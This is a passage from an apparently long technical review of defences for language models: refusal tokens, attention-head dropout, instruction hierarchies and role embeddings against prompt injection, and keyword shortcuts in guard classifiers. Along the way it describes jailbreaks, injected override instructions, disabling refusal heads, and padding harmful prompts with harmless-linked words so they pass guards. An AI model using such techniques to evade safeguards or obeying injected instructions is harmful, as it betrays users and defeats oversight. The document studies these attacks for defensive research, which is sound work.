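| Unusual sampling settings (AdvBench) | 89.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Role-play framing (ALERT) | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.02 |

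The fall from 93% to about 1% against prefilled replies is impressive, but preference optimisation did as well or slightly better against AutoDAN, nested stories and unusual sampling. The role-play result provides almost no evidence of transfer, since plain fine-tuning had already stopped that attack, probably because the harmful training requests also came from ALERT.

The same method cut attack success on an existing chat model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, from 92.1% to 0.4% with prefilled replies and from 82% to 10% with nested stories. On Llama 2, attack success with prefills of 5 to 40 tokens was slightly lower with the token (0.9% to 2.7%) than with recovery training (2.8% to 4.5%). The two Llama models started from different versions and were scored by different judges, so this gap is too small to matter much.

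### Detection and the inserted refusal

Much of this protection comes from the inserted words. Even base Llama 2 rarely gave harmful answers when Qi and colleagues started its reply with an apology, so almost any model would probably decline a request once the classification token has flagged it and the words are inserted.

Training adds the detection, but it doesn't seem to have changed how the rest of the model decides. When Li and Kim left the classification token out of the input, attack success on plain requests was 1.15% on AdvBench and 3.03% on HEx-PHI, compared with 1.15% and 3.33% for the model that had never had the token. Plain requests leave little room for improvement, so the same test with prefilled replies would be more informative.

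In separate ablations, removing the inserted text raised attack success, and so did removing the special attention rules. But the second ablation let the classification token attend to the whole conversation, and the reply could still attend to that token. It therefore measures the value of the 10-token windows, not the value of the signal.

The evidence for the signal itself comes from a single scenario. Li and Kim turned off the inserted refusal, asked a question about learning to cook, and injected a harmful instruction at the tenth token of the reply. Letting the reply attend to the classification token changed what the model wrote next, and giving that attention more weight strengthened the effect. So the signal can influence the reply through attention, but we don't know how often it would produce a refusal on its own. Li and Kim describe the influence of attention as subtle and hard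 to control, which is why they added the decoding rule.

In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) help explain why the inserted words are so effective. They measured how much each part of a model shifts its next-token scores towards refusal words and away from compliance words. In six Qwen models that reason before answering, harmfulness could be read from the activations throughout the reasoning, but the strong shift towards refusal came only at the start of the answer. A model may therefore detect harm in the middle of a reply without shifting towards refusal, and inserting a refusal supplies that shift.

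A comparison with the same inserted text and a separate classifier would show whether the new token is necessary. It may not be, because the classifier in *Any-Depth Alignment* uses an existing template marker. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues found that, within that marker, the token naming the assistant's role often separated harmful from harmless text best, whereas activations for the two stayed mixed at the last generated token. Ordinary chat models therefore already have a token from which a classifier can read the safety judgement well.

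### Harm, keywords or data source?

Li and Kim measured safety only by attack success. A token that flagged every request containing "blow up" would do just as well on their tests, and they did not use XSTest or any other test of over-refusal. The Mistral model's score for general conversation fell only slightly, from 7.56 to 7.38, which rules out constant false alarms on everyday requests. Its maths and general-knowledge scores also held up, but they are identical to the scores in an appendix that tests the model without the token. If both sets of scores come from the same runs, they can't show whether the token causes false alarms.

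The results for different settings of the decoding rule suggest that false alarms could be a problem. Under the nested-story attack, p stayed around 0.5. The attack succeeded 6% of the time when the software treated any p below 0.5 as harmful, but 66% of the time when p had to fall below 0.1. Attack success was 2% when the software acted on a single harmful verdict and 14% when it waited for five in a row. The safest settings are also the most likely to interrupt harmless replies, so choosing sensibly between settings requires knowing how often that happens.

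Extra context made detection worse, with attack success rising from 6% to 16% when the token could see the latest 20 tokens of the reply instead of 10. We would expect more context to improve a judgement of intent, so this suggests that the token reacts to striking words nearby, though the extra text may also have weakened a genuine signal.

The training labels may have encouraged this. For the extra pretraining phase, Li and Kim used Wikipedia text labeled by Llama Guard, which they say sometimes judges harmfulness by sensitive keywords alone. They had GPT-4 recheck the replies Llama Guard flagged during testing, but they describe no such check on the training labels, which they acknowledge may contain false positives. The labels are probably not the main weakness, because skipping the pretraining phase raised attack success only slightly, and the Mistral model never went through it.

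A more serious problem is that all the harmful fine-tuning requests came from ALERT and all the harmless ones from two other collections, LIMA and Alpaca. A classifier could therefore reach zero loss by recognising which collection a request came from. The token also works on AdvBench and HEx-PHI, so it has learned more than ALERT's format, but a rule based on alarming words would transfer to those sets too.

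*Safe Transformer* (Feng, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) is a better test of this problem. Its method puts the safety decision into a single bit inside a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Halfway through the layers, an added encoder reads the whole prompt and sets the bit to 1 for safe or 0 for unsafe. The later layers receive the bit through an extra attention step, along with some random bits that mostly affect the wording.

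Training has two stages. The first trains the encoder as a classifier on 18,000 safe prompts from one collection (Alpaca-GPT4) and 18,000 unsafe ones from another (PKU-SafeRLHF). The second freezes the encoder and teaches the later layers to obey the bit, with the loss

loss = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, s, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

Each of 9,000 harmless prompts x appears twice, with a helpful answer when the bit s is 1 and one of 12 stock refusals when s is 0. The model must therefore rely on s alone to determine whether to answer or refuse.

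Researchers can also set the bit by hand, so they can measure the classifier separately from the refusals it triggers. The table gives XSTest results in percent.

| Model | Harmless questions answered | Harmful questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.8 | 42.0 |
| Bit fixed at safe | 95.2 | 39.0 |
| Bit fixed at unsafe | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Bit set by the classifier | 32.8 | 99.5 |

The switch works almost perfectly, but the classifier is less reliable. It made almost no errors separating safe from unsafe prompts in held-out data from its two training collections. On XSTest, however, it blocked about two thirds of the harmless questions, including the one about killing a Python process. Feng and colleagues attribute that refusal to the word "kill".

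However, the classifier learned something about intent as well as keywords. XSTest's harmful and harmless questions share their alarming words, yet the classifier distinguished them better than the original model did, with sensitivity (d′) rising from 1.4 to 2.1. It also became extremely quick to refuse, as its refusal threshold (c) fell from 0.9 to −1.5.

XSTest can't fully separate a preference for keywords from a preference for one collection's style, because its questions come from neither collection. Taking the safe and unsafe prompts from the same collection would help. Feng and colleagues labelled a PKU-SafeRLHF prompt unsafe if a model had given at least one unsafe response to it, so they could presumably have used the remaining prompts as safe examples. However, their rule can mislabel harmless prompts, since a model can give an unsafe response to one.

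Relying on one bit is also risky, because the later layers have learned to help when the encoder's score is above zero, even if an attack pushed it there. The paper's headline attack success rate of 0% to 0.7% covers two of its three benchmarks. On the third, AdversarialQA, a suffix attack succeeded 18.6% to 20.4% of the time, compared with 29.6% for the original model and 5.8% for a version fine-tuned only on helpful answers. Feng and colleagues suggest that these prompts differ from the encoder's training data and that the suffix shifts its score. The added modules also reduced accuracy in school maths from 36.1% to 24.0%, perhaps because the training data contained no maths.

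### Which heads produce a refusal?

Attention-head dropout addresses a different kind of concentration. In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2025) reported that disabling a single head made Llama-2-7B-Chat respond to 16 times as many harmful queries. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, developed another way to find such heads. For each harmful prompt, they score head h by

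s_h = |O_h · r| / ‖r‖

where O_h is the head's output at the last token and r is the refusal direction. They then disable the highest-scoring heads and use Llama Guard to judge the replies.

In tests on four chat models, disabling a moderate number of attention heads greatly increased harmful replies. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 heads, and with 50 disabled it answered a harmful request that it normally refused. In Llama 2, a few heads ranked among the most important for all 50 test prompts. Most of the important heads were in the middle and later layers, whereas Zhou, Yu and colleagues had found them mainly in early layers. The two methods may identify heads with different functions.

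The score measures the size of a head's effect on refusal but ignores its sign, so a head that contributes +3 along the refusal direction and one that contributes −3 both score 3. This could matter a lot, because Weng and colleagues found that attention often pushes against refusal. In a typical model after safety training, the layers where attention made refusal less likely outweighed those where it made refusal more likely by a ratio of 1.2. Their measure compares harmful prompts with harmless ones layer by layer, so it doesn't identify which individual heads oppose refusal.

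Disabling heads can also damage the model in general. With 200 heads disabled, 46% of Qwen's replies were statements that it didn't understand the request, which Huang and colleagues rightly don't count as recovered safety. They don't report results for disabling the same number of random heads, which would show how much of the lost safety is specific to the heads they chose.

They also found that jailbreak prompts lower the combined score of the top eight heads, and concluded that attacks exploit the concentration of safety in those heads. That is possible, but the score measures contributions to refusal, which any successful attack has to weaken. We would expect the score to fall even if the attack worked earlier in the model, by keeping it from recognizing the harm.

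### Dropping heads during safety training

To spread refusal over more heads, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned each model with

loss = 0.2 · E[ −log π_drop(r | x) ] + 0.8 · E[ −log π(y′ | x′) ]

The first term uses the model's own replies r to 256 harmful requests x. Each time it runs, π_drop disables any given head with probability 0.5 and doubles the output of the remaining heads. The second term uses the model's own answers y′ to harmless Alpaca instructions x′, with all heads active. Apart from the dropout, the objective is the recovery loss of Qi and colleagues without any harmful text before the refusal.

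A small example shows why dropout favours spreading the refusal score across heads. Suppose four heads feed that score for the house question. In one model, a single head contributes 8 and the others nothing, and in another, each head contributes 2. With all heads active, both models have a margin of 8 and a logistic loss of about 0.0003. Dropout turns off each head half the time and doubles the contributions of the heads that stay on. The concentrated model then has a margin of 16 half the time and 0 the other half, for an average loss of 0.35. The spread-out model has a margin of 0 only when all four heads are off, which happens one time in 16, and its average loss is 0.048.

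The next table gives the percentage of harmful replies under four attacks, before and after this training. AutoDAN-GA and AutoDAN-HGA are two versions of an automated prompt search, SI-GCG optimises a suffix, and the "Adaptive" attack adjusts its prompts using the model's output probabilities.

| Model | AutoDAN-GA | AutoDAN-HGA | SI-GCG | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 38 → 0.7 | 71 → 0 | 80 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
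| Llama-3-8B | 100 → 0 | 100 → 1.3 | 74 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| Qwen-7B | 100 → 0 | 100 → 2 | 81 → 0 | 100 → 2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 100 → 0.7 | 100 → 21 | 75 → 8 | 100 → 4 |

These are some of the largest improvements from any of the training objectives, and over-refusal barely changed. On OR-Bench-Hard, it rose from 79.1% to 81.1% for Llama 2 and fell slightly for the other three models, for example from 14.5% to 13.3% for Qwen-2. General ability also changed little. The models evidently did not become more cautious in general. But the harmless requests had no attack text around them, so a model that refused anything resembling an AutoDAN prompt would get the same results. Huang and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they say the test conclusively rules out increased refusal as the explanation.

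It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from dropout. Huang and colleagues compared the new models only with the originals, not with models fine-tuned on the same data without dropout. They mention that dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.3 could cause overfitting and reduce general ability, but give no attack results for those rates.

The missing control matters because attack prompts optimised against one model can fail on another. In Li and Kim's experiments, AutoDAN prompts optimised against Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded 61.3% of the time on that model, but only 13.1% on a Llama 2 model with ordinary safety fine-tuning. If Huang and colleagues reused prompts from the original models, almost any retraining might have made many of those prompts fail. They ran the official code for each attack, which probably searched for new prompts against each new model, but they don't say so explicitly.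 Their results would be much more convincing if they included the control and confirmed that they searched for new prompts.

### More heads, same cue

Even if dropout spreads refusal over more heads, those heads can still rely on the same cue. In the four-head example, the loss depends only on how much each head contributes, so it would be just as low if all four responded to "blow up" as if all four responded to the intent to destroy a house. If they responded to "blow up", the balloon question would trigger all four.

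Ordinary dropout had the same limitation in *Gradient Starvation*. Redundancy protects a model against losing a head, but discouraging the model from relying on a phrase takes counterexamples such as the balloon question. Huang and colleagues' harmless Alpaca instructions contain few of those.

Because dropout disables heads on every harmful request during training and never on a harmless one, the model could learn to treat missing heads as a cue to refuse. Huang and colleagues found that they could disable more heads before their models became unsafe, and took this as evidence that safety had spread across heads. But a model that had learned to refuse when heads are missing would pass the same test. Disabling heads on harmless requests and counting the refusals would show whether the model had learned this cue.

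Spreading refusal over attention heads also leaves out the MLPs, the small networks in each transformer layer that process each token separately after attention has brought in information from other tokens. Weng and colleagues compared 18 pairs of models before and after safety and instruction training. Attention made harmful prompts easier to distinguish from harmless ones, mainly in early layers. In the trained models, MLPs contributed more to refusal than attention did. A median of 64% of the MLPs' contribution came from the last quarter of the layers, up from 23% before training.

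To test the connection, they also altered attention in earlier layers, which shifted the refusal score. Restoring the later MLP outputs to their original values removed much more of this shift than restoring the later attention outputs did. So refusal may stay concentrated in a few late MLPs no matter how many attention heads feed into them.

Training made the MLPs promote refusal more strongly in all 18 pairs, but did not consistently make harmfulness easier to read from the activations. Safety training may therefore mostly change how a model uses its representation of harm, although this measure of harmfulness could partly reflect vocabulary.

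### A penalty on attention weights

Dropout affects attention indirectly. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, put a loss on the attention weights themselves, to protect models from harmful examples in customers' fine-tuning data. The loss concerns the attention sink, a token, usually the first one in the text, that receives a great deal of attention despite having little meaning. For head h, let α_h be the average attention that the other tokens give to the sink. The method compares this value on two kinds of text:

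d_h = α_h(harmful requests with harmful answers) − α_h(harmful requests with refusals)

and fine-tunes the model with

loss = main loss + λ · average over heads of max(0, d_h)

A head that gives the sink an average weight of 0.6 while processing harmful answers and 0.5 while processing refusals has d_h = 0.1 and receives a penalty. Swapping the two weights removes the penalty.

The motivation is a correlation between the share of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data and the number of attention heads with a positive d_h. As the share rose from 0 to 50%, that number rose from 553 to 580 under one existing defence, a small change for a model with about a thousand heads. Liu, Lin and colleagues also disabled heads of each kind, which could have provided causal evidence, but they first report that disabling the heads with positive d_h reduced harmful replies, and then that it increased them.

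The defence itself seems to help. The share of harmful replies was on average 9.4 percentage points lower than with the constrained loss from Qi and colleagues, and 5.5 to 11.4 points lower than with five other defences. Accuracy on the customer's task was similar.

This loss doesn't specifically reward attention to intent. It compares different answers to harmful requests, and never includes a harmless request such as how to blow up a balloon. Attention weights add up to one, so a head that gives less attention to the sink must give more to other tokens, but giving it to "blow up" would satisfy the loss as well as giving it to "house". The head could also satisfy the loss by giving more attention to the sink when it processes refusals.

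Attention to the request itself seems to matter for safety. *DETAM* (Li, Jiang and Wei, 2025) examined the five attention heads most sensitive to jailbreaks and ran the same attacks with two system prompts, one calling the model a helpful assistant and the other a safe one. The heads gave much less attention to the harmful request under the "helpful" prompt. *DETAM* uses this kind of analysis to adjust attention while the model is running, without retraining it.

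A training loss could reward shifting attention to the words that state the request, but it would need labels for those words. These labels are hard to get when an attack rewords the request or spreads it over several messages. An attention head that attends to all of "blow up a balloon" also still passes on the alarming phrase "blow up", which can lead later layers to produce a refusal.

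## Can a model learn who is giving an instruction?

Whether an instruction is safe to follow can depend on who gives it. An email assistant should forward the latest invoices if its user asks, but not if the request appears in a stranger's email that the user wants summarised. The second case is a prompt injection attack. The model can't base this safety decision on the wording, because the same sentence is harmless in one case and harmful in the other. It has to identify each passage's role, meaning whether the passage comes from the operator's system prompt, the user or a tool.

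Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the operator outranks the user and text from tools counts only as data. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes this hierarchy as a core mechanism for keeping models controllable, but notes that recent evaluations found it brittle. Whose instructions to follow is one decision that should depend on the chat template, because the template marks the roles.

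### The same refusal wherever the override stands

In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether hierarchy training teaches a model to use roles. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on hierarchy training data and wrote system prompts for assistants in ten fields, such as finance and law. Each prompt named a kind of request that the assistant must refuse, and the user then made a request of that kind. The researchers also added an override sentence to either the user's message or the end of the system prompt, telling the model to ignore its constraints.

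The original GPT-3.5 refused 100% of the time when the override was in the user's message and 74% when it was in the system prompt. After fine-tuning, the rates were 99.8% and 99.2%. If the model had learned about roles, the gap should have widened, but it almost disappeared. The model had probably learned that override sentences signal an attack wherever they appear. It could learn this because the training data put adversarial instructions only in the user's text. The usual tests also put them only there, so a model could pass by memorising a pattern or by understanding roles.

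The experiment used only about 50 prompts. It is also debatable how often a model should refuse when its operator sets a constraint and then cancels it. But that doesn't explain why fine-tuning removed nearly all of the difference between the two positions.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, found related shortcuts in StruQ and SecAlign, two defences that fine-tune models to ignore injections. They put two harmless exam questions in one prompt. Llama 3 with StruQ refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second, compared with 0.5% and 4% without the defence. Attacks in the training data often come late in the prompt, so the models had learned to treat a late position as a sign of an attack. Training on attacks presented in one way may also fail to protect against attacks presented in another. In *TRACER* (2026), attacks in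 follow-up messages succeeded 18% of the time on average against models trained on them, but 53% of the time when the same text arrived as retrieved documents.

### Task type as a substitute for role

Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 examples that contained no attacks, so the model could not simply memorise attacks. Each example had a task in the system prompt and a user text that could be read as either data or an instruction. In one example, the task was to decide whether a question called for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical answer, and the user text was "What if humans could live forever?" The correct reply was "Hypothetical", rather than an essay on immortality.

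They then tested the model as a password checker, using attacks from two online games, Gandalf and Tensor Trust. It resisted many of them, but some easy ones still worked. For example, it would follow a user's request for a grammar check, which resembled the tasks in system prompts during training.

The researchers therefore ran a role-swap test, exchanging the system and user texts in their validation examples. A model that separates roles should then carry out the text that had been in the user role. The tested model's replies stayed largely the same, so it had been following whichever text looked like a familiar system task.

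The remedy was to add swapped examples to the training data, so that each kind of text appeared in both roles. This works like the matched harmless requests that teach a model not to refuse just because a request contains "blow up". The table shows the percentage of correct responses under attack.

| Attack | Original model | First training set | With swapped examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, summarisation | 10 | 90 | 94 |
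| Gandalf, ignore | 0 | 86 | 94 |
| Tensor Trust, prompt extraction | 4 | 33 | 96 |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | 4 | 33 | 72 |

### Nearness to the start of the text

In all these examples, the key instruction came first in the system prompt. Operators often begin with a more general line, such as "You are an AI assistant." When Wang and colleagues inserted harmless lines like this before the key instruction, the model trained with swapped examples became much easier to attack. The same lines did less damage when they were placed after the key instruction.

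They examined this more closely with a test in which the correct answer was "Yes" or "No" and the attack tried to make the model output another word. Accuracy fell from 100% to below 50% when they inserted text. Inserting blank tokens also weakened the model's resistance, as did changing only the position numbers so that the key instruction seemed further from the start.

The last result is good evidence that distance itself matters, because the words were identical. The model seems to have treated the text nearest the start as the operator's instruction and given everything after it roughly equal authority. When a general line came first, the password instruction had no more authority than the attack.

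Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found a similar pattern inside models. They placed identical web text inside different role markers and trained a linear classifier to identify the role from the model's activations. Because only the markers differed, the classifier could learn only their effect. When they applied it to system prompts, it rated tokens as less like system text the later they appeared, and inserting system markers made no difference.

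Style also outweighed the markers. In four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, text written like a user's message but marked as tool output still registered as 76% to 88% user text. Across 1,000 attempted injections, the success rate rose from 2% among those that registered least as user text to 70% among those that registered most.

### A gap in the position numbers

Wang and colleagues suspect that models rely on task type and position because the role markers are too weak a signal. Pretraining data contain few of these markers, and in a short prompt the system and user texts have nearly the same positions. Their method, position-enhanced fine-tuning, leaves a gap between the position numbers of the system text and those of the user text. The table shows a short prompt with a gap of 512.

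| Token | Ordinary position | Position with gap |
|---|---|---|
| Opening markers of the system turn | 0–3 | 0–3 |
| Extract | 4 | 4 |
| verbs | 5 | 5 |
| from | 6 | 6 |
| input | 7 | 7 |
| Marker that ends the system turn | 8 | 8 |
| Opening markers of the user's turn | 9–11 | 521–523 |
| Translate | 12 | 524 |

The gap in position numbers between the system and user turns puts every user token more than 512 positions from every system token, whatever the task. Otherwise, the last system token and the first user token would be one position apart. In the toy model of gradient starvation, training favours the stronger of two signals, and the gap strengthens the signal that always marks the role. Distances within each turn stay the same, so the model can still read the text normally. The gap would presumably be less distinctive if the system prompt were longer than 512 tokens.

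The next table compares ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning that also trains the marker embeddings, and the position gap. All three used the first training set, without swapped examples. The figures are again percentages of correct responses.

| Attack | Llama: ordinary | Llama: markers | Llama: gap | Gemma: ordinary | Gemma: markers | Gemma: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, summarisation | 90 | 93 | 85 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
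| Gandalf, ignore | 86 | 89 | 94 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Tensor Trust, prompt extraction | 33 | 35 | 62 | 70 | 75 | 92 |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | 33 | 32 | 37 | 37 | 37 | 50 |

The gap helps most against prompt extraction and slightly hurts Llama on one attack. It works much less well than better data against the task-type shortcut. Swapped examples raised Llama to 96% and 72% on the two Tensor Trust attacks, while with the gap it reached only 62% and 37%.

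Two methods of countering the start-of-text shortcut were compared on models trained with swapped examples. Adding training examples with general text before the key instruction helped, but gaps of 256 and 512 both did better on every attack, for Llama and Gemma. Llama's accuracy on ordinary password checks was slightly lower with the gaps, at 96% to 97%, compared with 98% after ordinary fine-tuning.

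Wang and colleagues argue that adding data means endlessly finding and patching shortcuts, whereas a stronger role signal addresses the cause. Their results support a more modest conclusion, since the most robust models were trained with both the gap and the swapped examples.

The setting is also simpler than most real uses. Everything in the system prompt is an instruction and everything from the user is data, whereas a chat assistant has to follow its user's instructions unless they conflict with the operator's. Wang and colleagues left this case out because a model could fail by missing the conflict rather than by mistaking the role. They also used fixed attacks on one kind of task, so an attacker who knows about the gap might do better.

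### Marking every token

Later methods build the role into the model's representation of each token. Part of the motivation is a proof in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) that perfect prevention is impossible while trusted and untrusted text share embeddings without an enforced separation. These methods need the surrounding software to label each passage, which is reasonable for an email assistant because the software can track which text came from an email.

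*Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) adds a learned vector to each token's embedding to mark the token's role. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) instead rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees. It splits each embedding into pairs of numbers and turns each pair (a, b) into (−b, a), so (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The word "forward" then has one representation in an instruction and a perpendicular one in an email.

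Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six models on ordinary instructions with no attacks, so every injection in the tests was new to the models. Compared with models that had only role markers and an explanatory prompt, rotation lowered average attack success from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark's text tasks and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another set of injections. Learned vectors hardly helped. To test whether rotation caused the improvement, they gave the injected text ordinary embeddings in a model trained with rotation, and the injections succeeded almost twice as often. The gains varied, and Llama 2 7B became slightly more vulnerable on one set of injections.

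A mark at the input may fade as the text passes through the layers. In Zverev and colleagues' tests, a classifier could separate instructions from data perfectly at the first layer with either method, but with learned vectors its accuracy later fell to about the level of an ordinary model. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, therefore add a separate learned vector at every layer:

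x′ᵢⱼ = xᵢⱼ + sⱼ(kᵢ)

where xᵢⱼ is the representation of token i at layer j, and sⱼ(kᵢ) is that layer's vector for the token's role kᵢ.

They trained on two kinds of handwritten injection and tested on four. Role markers alone stopped nearly all of them, including the two kinds not used in training, so those tests could not show which method was best. The methods did differ against an attack optimised with the model's gradients. The table gives that attack's success rate in percent.

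| Model and training | Markers | Vectors at input | Vectors at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuning | 38.0 | 48.1 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, preference optimisation | 29.1 | 46.6 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuning | 88.0 | 36.6 | 22.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, preference optimisation | 32.0 | 7.7 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning | 77.0 | 19.9 | 11.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, preference optimisation | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

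Using vectors at every layer worked best in all six cases. But the goal of every attack was to make the model print the same word, so the results may not carry over to attacks with more complicated goals.

### Limiting attention to untrusted text

Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, combine role vectors with two auxiliary losses and a change to attention. The losses are

(cosine similarity of e_system and e_user)² and max(0, ‖e_user‖ − ‖e_system‖ + m)

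where e_system and e_user are the role vectors and m is a margin. The first pushes the two vectors towards a right angle and the second makes the system's vector longer. The change to attention is a learned number for each pair of roles, added to the attention scores. It starts out strongly negative where the user's or assistant's tokens would attend to untrusted text.

On three unseen sets of injections, attack success was at most 0.05% for all four models, compared with up to 17.8% for the same fine-tuning without the added parts. The auxiliary losses contributed little to this reduction, since skipping the training stage that contained them barely changed attack success. Switching off the attention term in the finished Llama 3 model raised attack success to between 68% and 90%.

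The near-zero rates are less impressive than they look because the training data labels only the injected instruction as untrusted and treats the document around it as trusted. Real software can identify an email as external but not which sentence in it is an attack, so it would have to label the whole email as untrusted. The model could then barely read the email, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method suppresses legitimate content in the same way.

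In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a model to adjust how much each attention head attends to untrusted text. Each head has a gate between 0 and 1 for each kind of text. The gate multiplies the head's attention to that text, and the weights are then rescaled to add up to one. If a head divides its attention equally between the user's request and an injection, gates of 1 and 0.1 change the split to 91% and 9%. If the injection is in an email, other heads can still attend to the email so that the model can summarise it.

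The gates depend only on the labels, so training can't tie them to particular words or topics, which seems to prevent some shortcuts. Shilov and colleagues trained the gates on the same preference data as SecAlign, then tested each version of Llama-3.3-70B on school maths problems, each preceded by one worked example, with all the text marked as trusted. The original model's accuracy was 93.7%, the gated model's was 93.2%, and the SecAlign model's was 2.0%. The SecAlign model often answered the worked example instead of the actual question, much as Wang and colleagues' model had favoured the earliest instruction.

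The gates also resisted adaptive attacks better than SecAlign did. Shilov and colleagues trained other language models to write injections and recorded the highest success rate any of them reached. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, this was 97% without a defence, 85% with SecAlign and 10% with gates. For Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 99%, 82% and 1%. Attackers trained against the gates did worse than those trained against SecAlign, probably because they succeeded too rarely to learn much, so a better attacker might exceed 10%. An optimised attack with full access to GPT-OSS-20B's weights reached 50%, but needed about three times as much computation as without gates.

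Rotation did not transfer well to this setting. Shilov and colleagues' adaptation of ASIDE to GPT-OSS-20B could hardly call tools, and completed only 10% of tasks on a standard test of agents. Even with no attack present, the gates cut the share of tasks that Llama completed on another agent test from 33.7% to 18.3%. They also made GPT-OSS-20B less likely to warn users about injections in their email, with detection falling from 11.0% to 3.1%. No fixed boundary suits a task such as installing software from a web page, where the user wants the model to follow instructions that someone else wrote.

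## Do safety classifiers learn shortcuts too?

Many deployed systems use a guard model to block harmful requests and replies. The guard can stop a harmful reply even when the chat model's own training has failed to prevent it. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) reported in *WildGuard* that adding their guard to a chat system cut the success rate of jailbreak attacks from 79.8% to 2.4%.

Guards also affect how researchers train and evaluate chat models. Alibaba's Qwen team (2025) used its guard to reward a chat model during reinforcement learning. *Which Words a Model Fears* and *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) both used a guard to judge replies. In *Aegis2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) had a panel of language models label replies for a new data set, and chose the panel whose labels agreed best with WildGuard's. A shortcut in one guard can therefore spread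 to rewards, training labels and published attack success rates.

Even a change of style can affect a safety classifier's verdicts. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite replies as stories, which did not change how people labelled them. The classifier released with HarmBench then missed 36% of the harmful replies, up from 12%, while Llama Guard 3 missed 2%, down from 4%. The test had only 50 harmful replies, but the 24-point increase is larger than most differences between competing defences.

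### Keyword bias in prompts

Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, looked for shortcuts in guards that classify prompts. They measured how strongly each word w goes with a label y in the training data, using local mutual information:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log[ p(y | w) / p(y) ]

The first factor is how often the word and the label occur together. The second compares the label's frequency when the word is present with its frequency overall. Suppose half the data is harmless. A word that makes up 1% of the data and appears with the harmless label 90% of the time scores 0.009 × log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.005. A word that is a hundred times rarer but always appears with the harmless label scores only 0.00007. The measure therefore favours common words, which are the most useful shortcuts for a guard.

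In WildGuard's training data, the question mark and words such as "What" and "How" were most strongly associated with the harmless label. Harmful prompts were more often commands that began with equally innocuous words like "Write" or "Create". Language models wrote much of the data and tended to phrase harmless prompts as questions.

To test whether guards use such links, the team added up to 100 words linked to harmlessness to each of 683 harmful prompts. WildGuard then passed 20 of the prompts, and NemoGuard, a guard from Nvidia, passed 135. Judging by their usual detection rates on this benchmark, they would have passed about 5 and 40 without the added words. Strings of words linked to harm also caused more false alarms than strings of random words, although a meaningless list is a poor substitute for a harmless request.

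WildGuard did worse on several benchmarks where the keywords were distributed differently from its training data. In harmless training prompts, 33% of the words were harmless-linked and 17% were harmful-linked. XSTest's harmless questions have a similar mix (29% and 13%), and WildGuard's published scores imply that it flagged about 3 of the 250. JailbreakBench's harmless requests, which are commands, have a very different mix (4% and 31%), and WildGuard flagged about 45 of 100.

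Keywords may not explain that whole difference. Rao and colleagues had GPT-4 write harmless training prompts modelled on XSTest's ten types, so WildGuard was trained on questions very similar to XSTest's. Keyword shares also don't predict some of the other results. Harmful-linked words are about as common in the harmless prompts of WildGuardTest (28%) as in those of OR-Bench (30%), but 93% of the prompts WildGuard flagged in WildGuardTest were harmful, compared with 40% in OR-Bench.

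### Subtracting the shortcut

Tasawong and colleagues then tried to remove the keyword effect with counterfactual inference, which needs no retraining. Software shuffles the words of a prompt X, which destroys most of its meaning but keeps its keywords, and runs the guard on both versions. It then computes

adjusted score = f(X) − α · λ · f(shuffled X)

where f is the guard's raw score, λ depends on the share of keywords in the prompt, and α sets how much of the effect to remove. Let a positive score mean harmful, and suppose the house question scores 5, the balloon question scores 2 and the shuffled version of each scores 3. With α = 1 and λ = 0.8, the adjusted scores are 2.6 and −0.4, so the guard blocks only the house question.

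With α = 1, removing the effect of harmful-linked words raised WildGuard's average precision (the share of flagged prompts that were harmful) from 69.2% to 75.0%, but lowered its recall (the share of harmful prompts that it caught) from 93.6% to 86.3%. Removing the effect of harmless-linked words raised recall to 95.0% and lowered precision to 65.1%. Changing WildGuard's threshold would produce a similar tradeoff.

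One likely reason is that shuffling keeps "house" as well as "blow up", so the subtraction also removes evidence of intent. Another is that subtraction can't add anything the guard hasn't learned. In the toy model of gradient starvation, removing the phrase leaves the house and balloon questions with scores of 0.5 and −0.5. These are correct, but so close to zero that almost any other cue could reverse them.

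Tasawong and colleagues conclude that reducing a shortcut's influence is not enough, and that guards must also learn the intended features during training. Their experiment supports the first claim, though only for one guard and one method. They did not train a guard to rely on intent, so the second claim is a reasonable but untested inference.

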